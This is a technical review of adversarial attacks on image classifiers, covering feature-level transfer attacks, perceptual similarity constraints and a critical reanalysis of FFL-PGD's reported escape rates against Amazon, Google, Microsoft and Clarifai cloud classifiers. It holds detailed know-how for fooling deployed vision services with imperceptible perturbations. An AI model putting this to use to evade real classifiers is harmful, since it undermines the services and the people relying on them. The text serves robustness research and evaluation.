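Dispersion Reduction needs no label, no guide and no earlier attack. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, start from the observation that objects are hard to make out in a picture with very low contrast. They lower the "contrast" of a feature map by minimising the standard deviation of its values. For a feature map $a$ with $n$ values and mean $\bar a$, the push is

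$$p = -\frac{a-\bar a\mathbf{1}}{(n-1)\,\operatorname{Std}(a)}$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. Values above the mean go down and values below it go up. The original's features do not appear in the loss, so this push too is nonzero at the original image, unless the feature map is already flat.

Lu and colleagues explain why this should hurt a classifier with a simplified model in which the score of the correct class is a weighted sum of the features, $w_c^\top a$. A small step of size $\alpha$ along the push changes that score by

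$$\Delta y_c = -\alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w_c, a)}{\operatorname{Std}(a)}$$

(They print a different constant, which doesn't affect the sign.) The score falls whenever the covariance is positive, meaning that the class's larger weights tend to fall on the stronger features. They expect a positive covariance for a correctly classified image because the score for its correct class is high.

This argument doesn't always hold. If the dog score depends only on the ear, whose value of 2 is below the mean of 3, flattening raises the score. Even when the correct class's score falls, the label changes only if another class's score ends up higher. The argument also treats everything after the attacked layer as a single weighted sum, but the attack worked best on the middle layers of VGG16, which are followed by several nonlinear layers.

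The absence of a label matters most when the target isn't a classifier. Lu and colleagues computed the attack on ordinary image classifiers, then tried it on object detectors, networks that label every pixel, and Google's commercial service. Compared with the best rival attack, it left the detectors with a 52% lower mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detection, and lowered the corresponding score for pixel labelling by 31%.

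The Dispersion Reduction paper attributes the attack's transfer to low-level features that vision networks share, such as those of early convolutional layers. By that account, the attack targets low-level features, but flattening a middle layer of VGG16 also distorted the layers after it, so the high-level features changed too.

### Suppressing the features that support the class

Flattening treats every strong response alike. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, aimed more narrowly at the responses that support the current prediction. At each position in a feature map, their Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) takes the mean over all the filters. Features above that mean in the original image form the supporting set $S$ and those below it form the set $N$. The attack then maximises

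$$\log \lVert H(x')_N\rVert_2 - \log \lVert H(x')_S\rVert_2$$

summed over every nonlinear layer of the network.

For the dog photograph, the mean is 3, so only grass is in $S$. Lowering its response from 6 to 2 raises the objective from −0.99 to 0.11, while raising it from 6 to 10 lowers the objective to −1.50. A plain distance would be 4 for both changes. The rule selects grass even though grass is not part of the dog. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that a high response may not support the prediction and use the rule as a workable approximation.

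An attack on the class loss can leave much of the original image in the deep features. This can be measured by the cosine distance between the clean and attacked images' features just before the class scores, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. On ResNet-152, PGD on the class loss reached a distance of 0.49, while FDA reached 0.81. The difference was much smaller on Inception-v3, where PGD reached 0.51 and FDA reached 0.55.

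PGD also tended to move an image to a class the network had already ranked fairly high, while FDA tended to move it to an unrelated one. When PGD fooled ResNet-152, the new label had ranked about 21st out of 1,000 on the clean image, on average, compared with about 413th for FDA.

The clearest sign of lost content comes from a captioning network that used a fine-tuned copy of Inception-v3 to process images. Ganeshan and colleagues computed their attacks on the public version of Inception-v3, with a perturbation budget of 8. The network's CIDEr score, which measures how well its captions match human ones, was 103.2 on clean images, 48.0 after PGD, 4.9 after FDA and 2.8 on pure noise.

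Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, replaced FDA's mean with an estimate of how much each feature contributes to the correct class. Their attack, FIA, computes this estimate once, before the first step:

1. Make 30 copies of the original image and blank out a random 30% of the pixels in each (10% for targets trained to resist attacks).
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the features of one middle layer.
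3. Add up the 30 gradients and scale the result to length 1. Call it $w$.
4. Minimise $w^\top H(x')$ with momentum sign steps inside the pixel budget.

A single gradient is noisy and has large values outside the object, which Wang, Guo and colleagues attribute to quirks of the particular network. Blanking out different pixels in each copy of the image changes the noise, so it tends to cancel when the gradients are summed, while the parts that belong to the object remain.

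FIA pushes the features in the direction $-w$. If the dog score doesn't depend on the grass response, rises with the ear response and falls with the wheel response, the weights $w$ for grass, ear and wheel might be (0, 0.8, −0.6). FIA would then leave the grass response alone, lower the ear response and raise the wheel response.

### What each attack needs and where it pushes

The table gives each push at the unaltered dog photograph, for a single layer.

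| Attack | Push on grass, ear, wheel | Label | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature adversary | (−10, −4, 8) | Only to choose the guide's class | Yes |
| TAP, feature term | None yet | None (its class loss uses the network's prediction) | No |
| Intermediate Level Attack | (0, −1, 1) | Only if the first attack uses one | An earlier adversarial version of the same image |
| Dispersion Reduction | (−0.57, 0.19, 0.38) | No | No |
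| FDA | (−0.17, 0.40, 0.20) | No | No |
| FIA | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | Correct label | No |

The Activation Attack's push has the same direction as the feature adversary's, but its length is 1. Dispersion Reduction and FDA strengthen the ear response here because they don't use a label and depend only on how strong a response is.

Wang, Guo and colleagues tested whether direction matters in practice by running several losses on 1,000 images with a budget of 16 and ten steps. The figures show the share of images that fooled the target.

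| Loss | Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 | VGG16 to Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Class loss with momentum | 41.6% | 80.3% |
| Plain feature distance | 60.3% | 73.6% |
| FDA | 42.4% | 76.1% |
| FIA | 83.5% | 95.7% |

As in Zhou and colleagues' tests, a feature distance helped with an Inception surrogate but not with VGG16. FIA did much better with both. In a separate comparison that kept the feature layer fixed and varied only the weights, attacks weighted by the averaged gradient transferred better than those using a single gradient or no weights in every case tested. This is good evidence that transfer depends on the direction of a feature change as well as its size.

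The table is less fair to FDA, which is designed to cover all layers, because Wang, Guo and colleagues applied every feature attack to a single layer. In their tests, FDA fooled the Inception-v3 surrogate on 81.3% of images, while Ganeshan and colleagues had reached 99.8% on the same architecture with a quarter of the budget. All these results come from convolutional networks of the 2010s, so they are better for ranking the losses than for predicting success against a current classifier.

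Like the Intermediate Level Attack, FIA is limited because it fixes its push before the first step and never adjusts it as the features change. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that existing feature-level attacks, however many pixel steps they take, essentially take a single step in feature space along the direction of feature importance. P2FA instead changes the features several times, guided by their importance, and only then looks for pixels that produce the altered features. Liu and colleagues report that it transfers better than the leading earlier attacks. The final search resembles the one that Sabour and colleagues ran in 2016, except that the features to match are calculated rather than taken from a guide photograph.

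## Ways to hold low-level content still

A low-level term measures how much the altered image's edges, colours and coarse content differ from the original's. The simplest measures compare only pixel values, while others are based on experiments with human viewers or on a network's feature maps. Researchers have mostly paired these measures with a class loss, but an attacker could combine any of them with the high-level terms above.

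### The pixel budget in sky and in fur

An ℓ∞ budget of 8 treats every pixel alike, but human vision does not. A grain of ±8 levels shows up in a clear sky and disappears in an animal's fur, because a busy background hides small changes. Vision researchers call this contrast masking. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, turn it into a distance by dividing each pixel's change $\delta_i$ by the standard deviation of that pixel and its eight neighbours:

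$$D(x',x) = \sum_i \frac{|\delta_i|}{\operatorname{SD}(x_i)}$$

If the standard deviation is 2 in the sky and 40 in the fur, a change of 8 levels counts as 4 in the sky and 0.2 in the fur. In a perfectly flat area the formula divides by zero, so an attacker has to add a small constant.

PGD tends to push pixel changes to the edge of the budget, which makes the grain worse. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, trace the visible colour speckle in strong transfer attacks to these pixels. They add a penalty on the largest single change, $\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$, to discourage large changes even within the budget. The penalty is the same whether the change falls on smooth sky or textured fur.

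### Smooth perturbations

The smoothness term in TAP, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, depends on how neighbouring pixels change together:

$$\eta \sum_i \big| R_i(x'-x) \big|$$

$R_i$ is the average of the perturbation over the 3-by-3 block around pixel $i$, and $\eta$ is a weight. If the attack brightens the whole picture by 8 levels, every block average is 8. In a checkerboard of +8 and −8, five of the nine values in a block have one sign and four have the other, so each block average has a magnitude of only about 0.9.

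TAP adds the term to an objective that it maximises, so the term rewards brightening the whole picture nine times as much as adding the checkerboard. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless describe it as penalising jumps between neighbouring pixels. A low-level term based on a blurred copy of the image would penalise the brightening, because it subtracts the change in the blurred copy. TAP's term is not a low-level term in this sense, and only the pixel budget keeps the image's coarse content close to the original.

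The term is meant to help the attack transfer to other networks. Zhou and colleagues argue that a network's filters average out fine-grained perturbations layer by layer, so a smooth perturbation is more likely to survive in a network the attacker has never seen.

### Structural similarity as a limit

SSIM can serve as a constraint during the attack as well as a score afterwards. For one window of the original and altered images, with means $\mu$ and $\mu'$, standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, and covariance $\sigma_{xx'}$, its usual form is

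$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu\mu'+C_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2}, \qquad \mathrm{DSSIM} = \frac{1-\mathrm{SSIM}}{2}$$

The left fraction compares brightness, and the right fraction compares contrast and structure together. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the fractions stable. DSSIM turns the similarity into a distance, which is 0 for identical images.

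This formula already accounts for contrast masking. With the usual constant for a 0–255 scale, $C_2 \approx 58.5$, fine grain of ±8 levels that is unrelated to the texture lowers the right-hand fraction to about 0.51 in the sky but only 0.98 in the fur. Brightening the whole sky from 180 to 188 leaves SSIM at 0.999. A tight DSSIM limit therefore rules out grain in the sky but allows a smooth shift in brightness. A penalty on a blurred copy allows the grain and discourages the shift.

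Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, used DSSIM in an attack on classifiers that reuse layers of a public network. The attack moves the image's deep features towards those of a target image, and adds the penalty $\lambda\max(0, d-P)^2$ if the DSSIM distance $d$ from the original exceeds a limit $P$. With $P=0.003$ (an SSIM of 0.994), 92.6% of targeted attacks on a face-recognition model succeeded, and the researchers could not see the changes.

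They then replaced DSSIM with an ℓ2 limit that gave a similar success rate, but this left noticeable "tattoo-like" patterns on the faces. The comparison supports DSSIM, though it relies on their own inspection of the images. They also chose the DSSIM limits by eye, at 0.005 for irises and 0.01 for traffic signs, so there is no single value above which changes become visible. A more recent attack, *DASH* (2025), also constrains SSIM and gets similar results with LPIPS, a feature-based distance.

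### Colour as people perceive it

Equal changes in red, green and blue do not look equally large. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, illustrate this with a bright green square. The same random changes of up to 15 levels are visible in the green channel but not in the blue channel.

Their attacks measure the change with CIEDE2000, a standard formula for the difference between two colours:

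$$\Delta E_{00}=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\Delta L'}{k_L S_L}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}\right)^2+\Delta R}$$

$$\Delta R = R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{k_C S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{k_H S_H}$$

$\Delta L'$, $\Delta C'$ and $\Delta H'$ are the differences in lightness, chroma (how vivid the colour is) and hue. The $S$ weights and $R_T$ are corrections based on large studies of human colour vision, and the $k$ values are usually 1. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally can't see a colour difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

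PerC-AL, the faster of the two attacks by Zhao and colleagues, has no weight $\lambda$ to tune. At each iteration, it takes a step that improves the class loss if the image does not yet fool the classifier, and otherwise takes a step that reduces the image's total colour distance, which is the Euclidean length of the vector of per-pixel $\Delta E_{00}$ values. The image repeatedly crosses the classifier's decision boundary, and the attack keeps the successful version with the smallest colour distance. The distance has zero gradient at the clean image, but this causes no problem because a clean image that the classifier gets right first receives a class-loss step.

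In a targeted white-box test on 1,000 images, PerC-AL succeeded on every image, as did DDN, a comparable attack that minimises the ordinary ℓ2 length of the change. The average colour distance was 57.1 for PerC-AL and 111.7 for DDN. But PerC-AL's largest change to a single value averaged 17.0 levels, compared with 7.6 for DDN. A pixel budget of 8 would therefore rule out many of PerC-AL's images, even though they are closer to the originals in perceived colour than DDN's.

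The method works best in smooth areas with saturated colour. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it does poorly in smooth areas with little saturation, such as an overcast sky. They also tried giving colour changes less weight in heavily textured areas, which moved more of the perturbation out of smooth areas.

### Distances between feature maps

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares two images by their feature maps in a trained network. At each position in layer $l$, it rescales the list of filter responses to length 1, which gives $\hat g_l$. It then divides by the square root of the layer's width times its height, so that a layer does not count for more just because its grid is larger, and joins all the layers into one long list:

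$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right), \qquad d(x,x')=\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2$$

Laidlaw and colleagues put a bound on this version of LPIPS in their two attacks, PPGD and LPA. The original LPIPS also gives the features weights learned from human judgements.

A test of the LPIPS distance used about 14,000 judgements by crowd workers, who saw two images for one second each and reported whether they were the same or different. The images came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Even an untrained network gave a better correlation than ℓ2 distance. These correlations use the average for each attack, so they are weaker evidence of how well LPIPS predicts whether people will notice a change to a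 particular image.

The bound also changes the direction of each step. For a small step, PPGD approximates the best direction as

$$\delta \propto (J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla_x L$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of $\phi$ and $L$ is the class loss. The inverse enlarges the parts of the gradient that barely change the LPIPS features and shrinks the parts that change them a lot. Inverting such a large matrix is impractical, so PPGD approximates the result with the conjugate gradient method, which solves the equations step by step.

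Whether two images count as close depends on the network that supplies the features. *R-LPIPS* (2023) replaces LPIPS with a version built to withstand adversarial examples. A classifier trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method to resist LPIPS-bounded attacks was highly vulnerable to attacks bounded by R-LPIPS. Some of this vulnerability may come from a looser limit, since a given value of one distance has no fixed equivalent in the other.

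### Why early layers cannot stay completely still

If the low-level term uses an early feature map, it conflicts directly with the high-level term. Let $E(x)$ be the output of an early layer, and let $F$ stand for all the layers from there to the deep one, so that

$$H(x)=F(E(x))$$

If $E(x')=E(x)$, then $H(x')=H(x)$, because the later layers receive only the early layer's output. Wang, Yao and colleagues rely on the same fact when they copy a target image's features. If the two images' features match exactly at one layer, the network gives both images the same label, whatever the weights of the later layers. Some networks have shortcut connections that skip layers, but the argument still holds if $E$ is the output of a whole block that no shortcut bypasses.

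An attack on deep features therefore needs some difference in the early layers, and it succeeds by finding a small one that later layers amplify. Suppose two early features change by $u_1$ and $u_2$, and one deep feature changes by $10u_1+u_2$. The changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally large in the early layer, but they move the deep feature by 10 and by 1. With a high-level weight of 1, the objective is

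$$(10u_1+u_2)^2-\lambda(u_1^2+u_2^2)$$

For a given size of early change, the deep change is largest in the direction (10, 1), where its squared size is 101 times that of the early change. If $\lambda$ is above 101, every change lowers the objective, so the best attack is to leave the image unchanged. If $\lambda$ is below 101, the attacker can keep raising the objective by moving further in the direction (10, 1), until the pixel budget or the network's nonlinearity limits the gain.

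An attacker can avoid this all-or-nothing conflict by holding a blurred copy of the image fixed. Blurring discards fine detail that the network can still use, so the attacker can change the deep features through that detail. SSAH uses a wavelet transform to separate out the coarse content for the same purpose. LPIPS includes deep layers as well as early ones. If an attacker computes it on the network whose deep features they want to change, the low-level term penalises much of what the high-level term rewards. They can partly avoid this conflict by using only the early layers or by computing the distance on a different network.

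Sabour and colleagues measured high feature overlap in early layers and low overlap in late ones, which is evidence that later layers amplify small early differences. Wang, Yao and colleagues also found that early features are hard to change. When they copied a target face's features at layer 13 or later of a 16-layer network, at least 88% of targeted attacks succeeded. At layer 10 or earlier, only about 1% succeeded under the same DSSIM limit.

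### What the constraints cost

An attacker with access to a network's gradients can hold an image's coarse content still and succeed almost as often. When *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* added its low-frequency constraint, the attack's white-box success rate on ImageNet fell from 98.56% to 98.01%, while the distortion of low frequencies fell from 1.05 to 0.06.

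Leaving an image's low frequencies unchanged can weaken an attack more when the target has defences. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted a momentum attack to chosen frequencies using the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into patterns from coarse to fine. Keeping only the lowest 18% of the components made the attack much stronger against leading defences from a 2017 competition. The winning defence cleaned each image with a denoiser before classification, but the denoiser gave no protection against low-frequency perturbations. Restricting the attack to high, middle or random frequencies worked less well, so the advantage came from the low frequencies themselves rather than from having fewer components to search.

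These low-frequency perturbations were also visible at the competition's budget of 16 levels. An attacker who protects coarse content can't use the changes that were most effective against these defences. The attacker loses less on undefended networks, where restricting perturbations to low frequencies did not improve transfer and weakened white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, the restriction also reduced white-box success against a defended network, from 54.6% with all frequencies to 37.0% with the lowest 8 by 8.

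Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with their smoothness term. Adding it alone to the basic iterative method strengthened the attack on all four networks trained to resist adversarial examples, but weakened it on the surrogate and, slightly, on two ordinary networks.

Low-frequency changes can be invisible if they are small enough. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) tested an attack that searches for perturbations by querying the target model. Against defended models, the attack usually found an imperceptible perturbation when it searched low frequencies, but consistently failed when it searched with ordinary noise.

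Evidence is mixed on whether less visible attacks transfer less well to other models. When images were crafted against Inception-v3 with a high-confidence setting, 7.2% of PerC-AL's images fooled VGG-16, compared with 5.7% of DDN's. Iterative FGSM reached 10.6%, but with five times PerC-AL's colour distance. *AdvAD* (2025) reports a clear negative correlation between transfer and imperceptibility. *SCOOTER* (2025), which used human ratings of visibility, found no consistent relationship for most of the attacks it tested.

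Part of the disagreement may come from comparing attacks at the same pixel budget. At a budget of 16, stronger transfer attacks generally look worse, but they may need a smaller budget to fool the same number of networks. When Dai and colleagues varied the budget from 2 to 32 levels and compared attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks scored better on almost every image-quality measure. At a budget of 16, their penalty on the largest change also reduced LPIPS by 17% on average without lowering success. Their success rate averages results on seven unseen networks and the surrogate itself, so it doesn't measure transfer alone.

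## FFL-PGD: its loss function and its test on four cloud classifiers

FFL-PGD, short for Fast Featuremap Loss PGD, is a transfer attack on commercial image classifiers. Goodman developed it at X-Lab, a security research group at the Chinese technology company Baidu, to avoid the drawbacks of two other kinds of attack. Attacks that rely on a service's outputs need many queries. One that Goodman cites succeeded on 95.5% of images but took 104,342 queries on average. Ordinary transfer attacks need few queries or none, but the attacker has to find a public model that does the same task as the service.

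FFL-PGD starts from a public network, retrains a small part of it on the target cloud service's labels, and runs PGD on the result with a loss that also rewards change in deep features. Goodman and three colleagues presented it in May 2019 at DEF CON China, a security conference. They reported a success rate above 90% on four services, with two queries per image. The January 2020 version of the paper repeats both figures.

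### A surrogate with borrowed features

The surrogate is ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Goodman picked it for its high ImageNet accuracy, reasoning that a more accurate network extracts better features. He froze all the feature layers and retrained only the last layer. The slides for *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, a later talk on the attack, describe the new last layer as a two-way classifier ("Cat or not?"). The service under attack supplies the training labels, and the training images include the ones the attack will later alter.

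The study trained its surrogate on 200 images, which is very few for the job. ResNet-152 reduces a 224-by-224-pixel image to 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers, averages each grid, and passes the averages to its last layer. A weighted sum of 2,048 numbers can almost always reproduce any assignment of two labels to 200 images. The surrogate can therefore match the service's label on every training image and still have a different decision boundary between those images. The slides mention a penalty on large weights, which may help, but neither they nor the paper reports how often the surrogate and a service agree on new images.

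The cloud classifiers' labels also gave the surrogates little information that a person could not have supplied. Amazon and Google each labelled 197 of the 200 unaltered images correctly and Clarifai labelled 195 correctly, so three of the four surrogates were trained on almost the same labels. Microsoft's labels differed more, with 44 errors.

Because the feature layers stay frozen, the attack uses the deep features of the public ResNet-152 and the same formula for the high-level term for all four services. The queries can affect only the class loss.

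"Two queries per image" seems to mean one query to get a training label and one to submit the finished adversarial image. The attack doesn't query the service while it computes the perturbation. If the surrogate also learned from the 100 pictures of other animals, as a cat-or-not classifier presumably must, their labels add one more query for each cat attacked, which still leaves the total far below 104,342. A transfer attack that uses an unmodified public network as its surrogate needs no queries before the final submission, so the low count comes from using a surrogate and not from the new loss.

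### The class loss and its clamp

In the notation of the earlier sections, the loss that Goodman prints is

$$L = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big) + \beta\,\lVert H(x')-H(x)\rVert_2$$

$Z_i$ is the surrogate's score for label $i$ before the network converts scores into probabilities, and $t$ is the label of the unaltered image. $H$ is the output of the last convolutional layer. The constants are $\kappa=200$ and $\beta=0.1$.

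PGD adjusts the image to make $L$ as large as possible. If the surrogate gives "cat" a score of 12 and "not cat" a score of 2, the inner difference is −10. Raising this difference above zero changes the surrogate's label.

The class loss comes from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but Carlini and Wagner use it in the opposite direction. They minimise the expression, and their $t$ is the wrong label they want the classifier to give. If that label is "dog", the expression falls as the dog score rises relative to the highest other score, until it reaches $-\kappa$. With $\kappa=0$, the value in their main attacks, it stops falling once "dog" is level with the best other label, and with $\kappa=20$ it falls until "dog" leads by 20. A larger $\kappa$ therefore gives a more confident mistake, which Carlini and Wagner recommend when testing whether adversarial examples transfer.

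FFL-PGD maximizes its loss, so the lower limit on the class loss matters only if the "cat" logit leads by more than 200 at the start. The class loss is then fixed at −200 and has zero gradient. The feature term has no usable gradient at the clean image either, so an attack without a random start would never change the image. Such a lead should almost never occur, since it corresponds to odds of roughly $10^{87}$ to 1. For practically every image, $\kappa=200$ and $\kappa=2{,}000$ give the same attack.

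Goodman nevertheless describes $\kappa$ as Carlini and Wagner do, as a control on confidence, and calls 200 its "empirical value". If he found that value by trial and error, the code may have used a version of the loss in which $\kappa$ has an effect. One candidate is an upper limit, $\min(\cdot,\kappa)$, which would stop the class loss from rewarding a wrong label's lead beyond 200. Few attacks would reach that limit, so the result would be much the same, with the class loss favoring a larger lead until the attack runs out of steps or budget.

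Using a difference of raw scores as the class loss also makes it easier to combine with a second loss term. A fixed weight between two terms suits the whole run only if they stay in proportion, and the gradient of a difference of raw scores does not vary as widely as that of cross-entropy, the usual class loss. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, the average gradient of cross-entropy rose from about $2^{-20}$ around the clean image to $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, a difference of more than 500,000 times.

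### How much the feature term counts

With a two-way surrogate one can work out what $\beta=0.1$ does. Take $H$ to be the output of ResNet-152's last block. Only an average and a weighted sum come after it, so the class loss is a linear function of the deep features:

$$Z_{\text{other}}(x')-Z_{\text{cat}}(x') = v^\top H(x') + b$$

Here $b$ is a constant. Let $w$ be the difference between the last layer's weights for "not cat" and for "cat". Then $v$ holds each entry of $w$ divided by 49, repeated at all 49 positions of the corresponding grid. The push on the deep features, in the sense used for the other feature attacks, is

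$$p = v + \beta\,\frac{H(x')-H(x)}{\lVert H(x')-H(x)\rVert_2}$$

The first part stays constant during the run, with length $\lVert w\rVert/7$. The second part appears as soon as the features have moved and always has length 0.1. The two have the same length when $\lVert w\rVert=0.7$.

Goodman does not report the size of the weights, so readers can tell little about the balance between the terms from the value 0.1 alone. Doubling every number in the last layer would leave all the surrogate's labels unchanged and halve the relative strength of the feature term. Longer training could have a similar effect, because a classifier that already separates its training images can keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its weights. The weight penalty in the slides counteracts this growth.

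Suppose there are only two deep features, a cat's ear and grass, and the surrogate uses only the ear. After a few steps the ear response has fallen by 3 and the grass response has risen by 4, so the features have moved a distance of 5. The feature term adds $0.1\times(-0.6,\,0.8)=(-0.06,\,0.08)$ to the push. If $v=(-2,\,0)$, the total is $(-2.06,\,0.08)$, which is almost the same as $v$. If $v=(-0.05,\,0)$, the total is $(-0.11,\,0.08)$, and the push to raise the grass response is almost as strong as the push to lower the ear response.

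The surrogate's label does not depend on grass, so a class loss would never reward a change in the grass response. The feature term does reward it, which could help against a service that has a different last layer and may well use that response. Goodman assumes that the main services build on the same public networks as the surrogate. But nothing in the feature term indicates which extra changes would matter to the service. The term enlarges whatever change the class loss began, much as the Intermediate Level Attack enlarges the change made by an earlier attack, except that here the direction can drift from step to step.

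Goodman writes that a larger $\beta$ gives better transfer, but reports results only for $\beta = 0.1$. The claim is doubtful as a general rule, since Wang, Guo and colleagues found that a plain feature distance helped with an Inception-v3 surrogate but not with VGG16. These results don't settle whether a larger $\beta$ helps with ResNet-152.

### A low-level aim without a low-level term

*Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud* appeared in 2020 as both a paper and a talk. In the paper, Goodman and three colleagues say that FFL-PGD's objective is to reduce low-level differences from the original image and increase high-level ones. They say experiments show that this strategy greatly improves the attack. They give no formula and refer the reader to Goodman.

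The formula in the FFL-PGD paper has a class loss and a high-level term. Neither the first version of the paper nor the third includes a penalty for changes in edges, colours, textures or coarse brightness, so $\lambda$ is zero in the general objective. Like ordinary PGD, FFL-PGD relies on the size of its steps and the limit on pixel changes to preserve the original's low-level content.

The loss function may once have had a third term, or been meant to have one. Directly below the formula, Goodman says that $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ set the relative importance of each loss, but the formula contains only $\beta$. A few lines later he mentions attacks that combine a class loss with a "distance loss", which penalizes the size of the perturbation. An earlier draft may have included such a penalty with weight $\varepsilon$. The mention of $\varepsilon$ may also be a slip, since it is the step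 size everywhere else in the description of PGD.

The slides complicate the matter further. They say that the feature loss "can be simplified as" a formula, and that "Different layers have different attention weights". This suggests a fuller version that adds up distances from several layers:

$$\sum_l a_l\,\lVert H_l(x')-H_l(x)\rVert_2$$

Whether the sum matches the 2020 paper's description depends on the signs of the weights $a_l$. It does if they are negative for early layers and positive for late ones. If all are positive, the sum also rewards changes to edges and colours, as the feature term in Zhou and colleagues' TAP does, and the description is wrong. The remark about attention weights fits both readings. It also doesn't establish that the multi-layer version, if there was one, produced the published results, which the 2020 paper attributes to the study whose printed loss has two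 terms.

Loose use of the term "low-level" may have contributed. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, Wei and colleagues (2019) train a network to generate adversarial images using what they call a high-level class loss and a low-level feature loss. The low-level loss manipulates the feature maps that object detectors rely on to make the images transfer better, rather than to preserve anything. By that usage, FFL-PGD's feature-map distance is also a low-level loss. This would explain the words "low-level", but not the statement that the objective reduces a low-level difference.

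### Escape rates on the four services

Goodman took 100 cat pictures and 100 pictures of other animals from ImageNet's validation set, and attacked only the cats. An attack counted as an escape if the service's top label for the altered picture was not "cat". He ran FFL-PGD and PGD with step sizes from 1 to 8 and found that larger steps raised the escape rate.

The rates at each step size, and all the rates for PGD, appear only on a graph. For each service, a summary table gives one number for FFL-PGD and one for a set of simple transformations (random noise, rotation and the removal of colour).

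| Service | Clean cats labelled correctly | Escape rate, FFL-PGD | Escape rate, simple transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99 of 100 | 90% | 54% |
| Google | 97 of 100 | 88% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 58 of 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Clarifai | 97 of 100 | 100% | 98% |

The four FFL-PGD rates average 94.5%, which fits the abstract's "over 90%", but the rates for Amazon and Google are not above 90%. The difference hardly matters with so few images. If 90 of 100 images escape, the attack's true rate on similar pictures could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. If 88 escape, as with Google, the range is about 80% to 93%.

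Those ranges account only for random variation in the sample of similar cat pictures. A car or a street scene might be easier or harder to disguise than a cat. The surrogate also chose between only two labels, whereas a service has thousands. The pictures came from the same dataset that ResNet-152 was trained on, though from its validation set, and the surrogate might work less well on photographs from other sources.

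Microsoft's row needs more care because an escape rate counts every image with a wrong top label, and Microsoft got 42 of the 100 cats wrong before anyone altered them. An attack that changed nothing would therefore have a 42% escape rate. If those 42 stayed wrong, a rate of 71% would mean that the attack fooled the service on only half of the 58 cats it had recognised. Carlini and Wagner point out the same effect in white-box tests, where an attack can succeed without changing an image that the classifier already gets wrong.

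Microsoft's final figure of 100% still holds despite this objection, because it requires all 58 images that were classified correctly before the attack to have changed classification. But it is then based on 58 images instead of 100, and is compatible with a true rate as low as 94%. The lower parts of Microsoft's curve, where much of the comparison with PGD is made, are less reliable. The correction is small for the other services. Excluding the clean errors, and assuming they stayed errors, lowers Amazon's rate from 90% to 89.9% and Google's from 88% to 87.6%.

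Later studies handle the problem in two ways. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) tested Google's service on 500 images that the service had first labelled correctly. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports the attack results alongside the accuracy on unaltered images, which ranged from 47.0% to 81.3% on four Chinese services.

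It is also unclear what kind of mistakes the services made. A commercial classifier returns labels from its own vocabulary, often several at once and some more general than others. If the top label changes from "cat" to "mammal", the image counts as an escape, just as it would if the label changed to "toaster". Goodman gives no rule for near-synonyms or broader categories. General labels might also explain Microsoft's odd baseline, though this is a guess. A service that favoured labels such as "animal" would do badly on a test for the word "cat", but it could still get 98 of the 100 other animals right, as Microsoft's did, if "correct" there meant only "not cat".

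### Noise as a baseline

The simple transformations, which need no surrogate model or gradients, are a useful baseline for these numbers. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) reports the same clean-image results and the same escape rates for these transformations. With suitable settings, each of the two kinds of random noise fooled Google, Microsoft and Clarifai on nearly all the cat images. The simple transformations fooled Google's classifier more often than FFL-PGD did.

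The Gaussian noise, with a variance of 0.05 to 0.20, was heavy enough to make the noisy images easy to tell from the originals. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, even the lowest variance gives a standard deviation of about 57 brightness levels out of 255 and a PSNR of about 13 dB before clipping.

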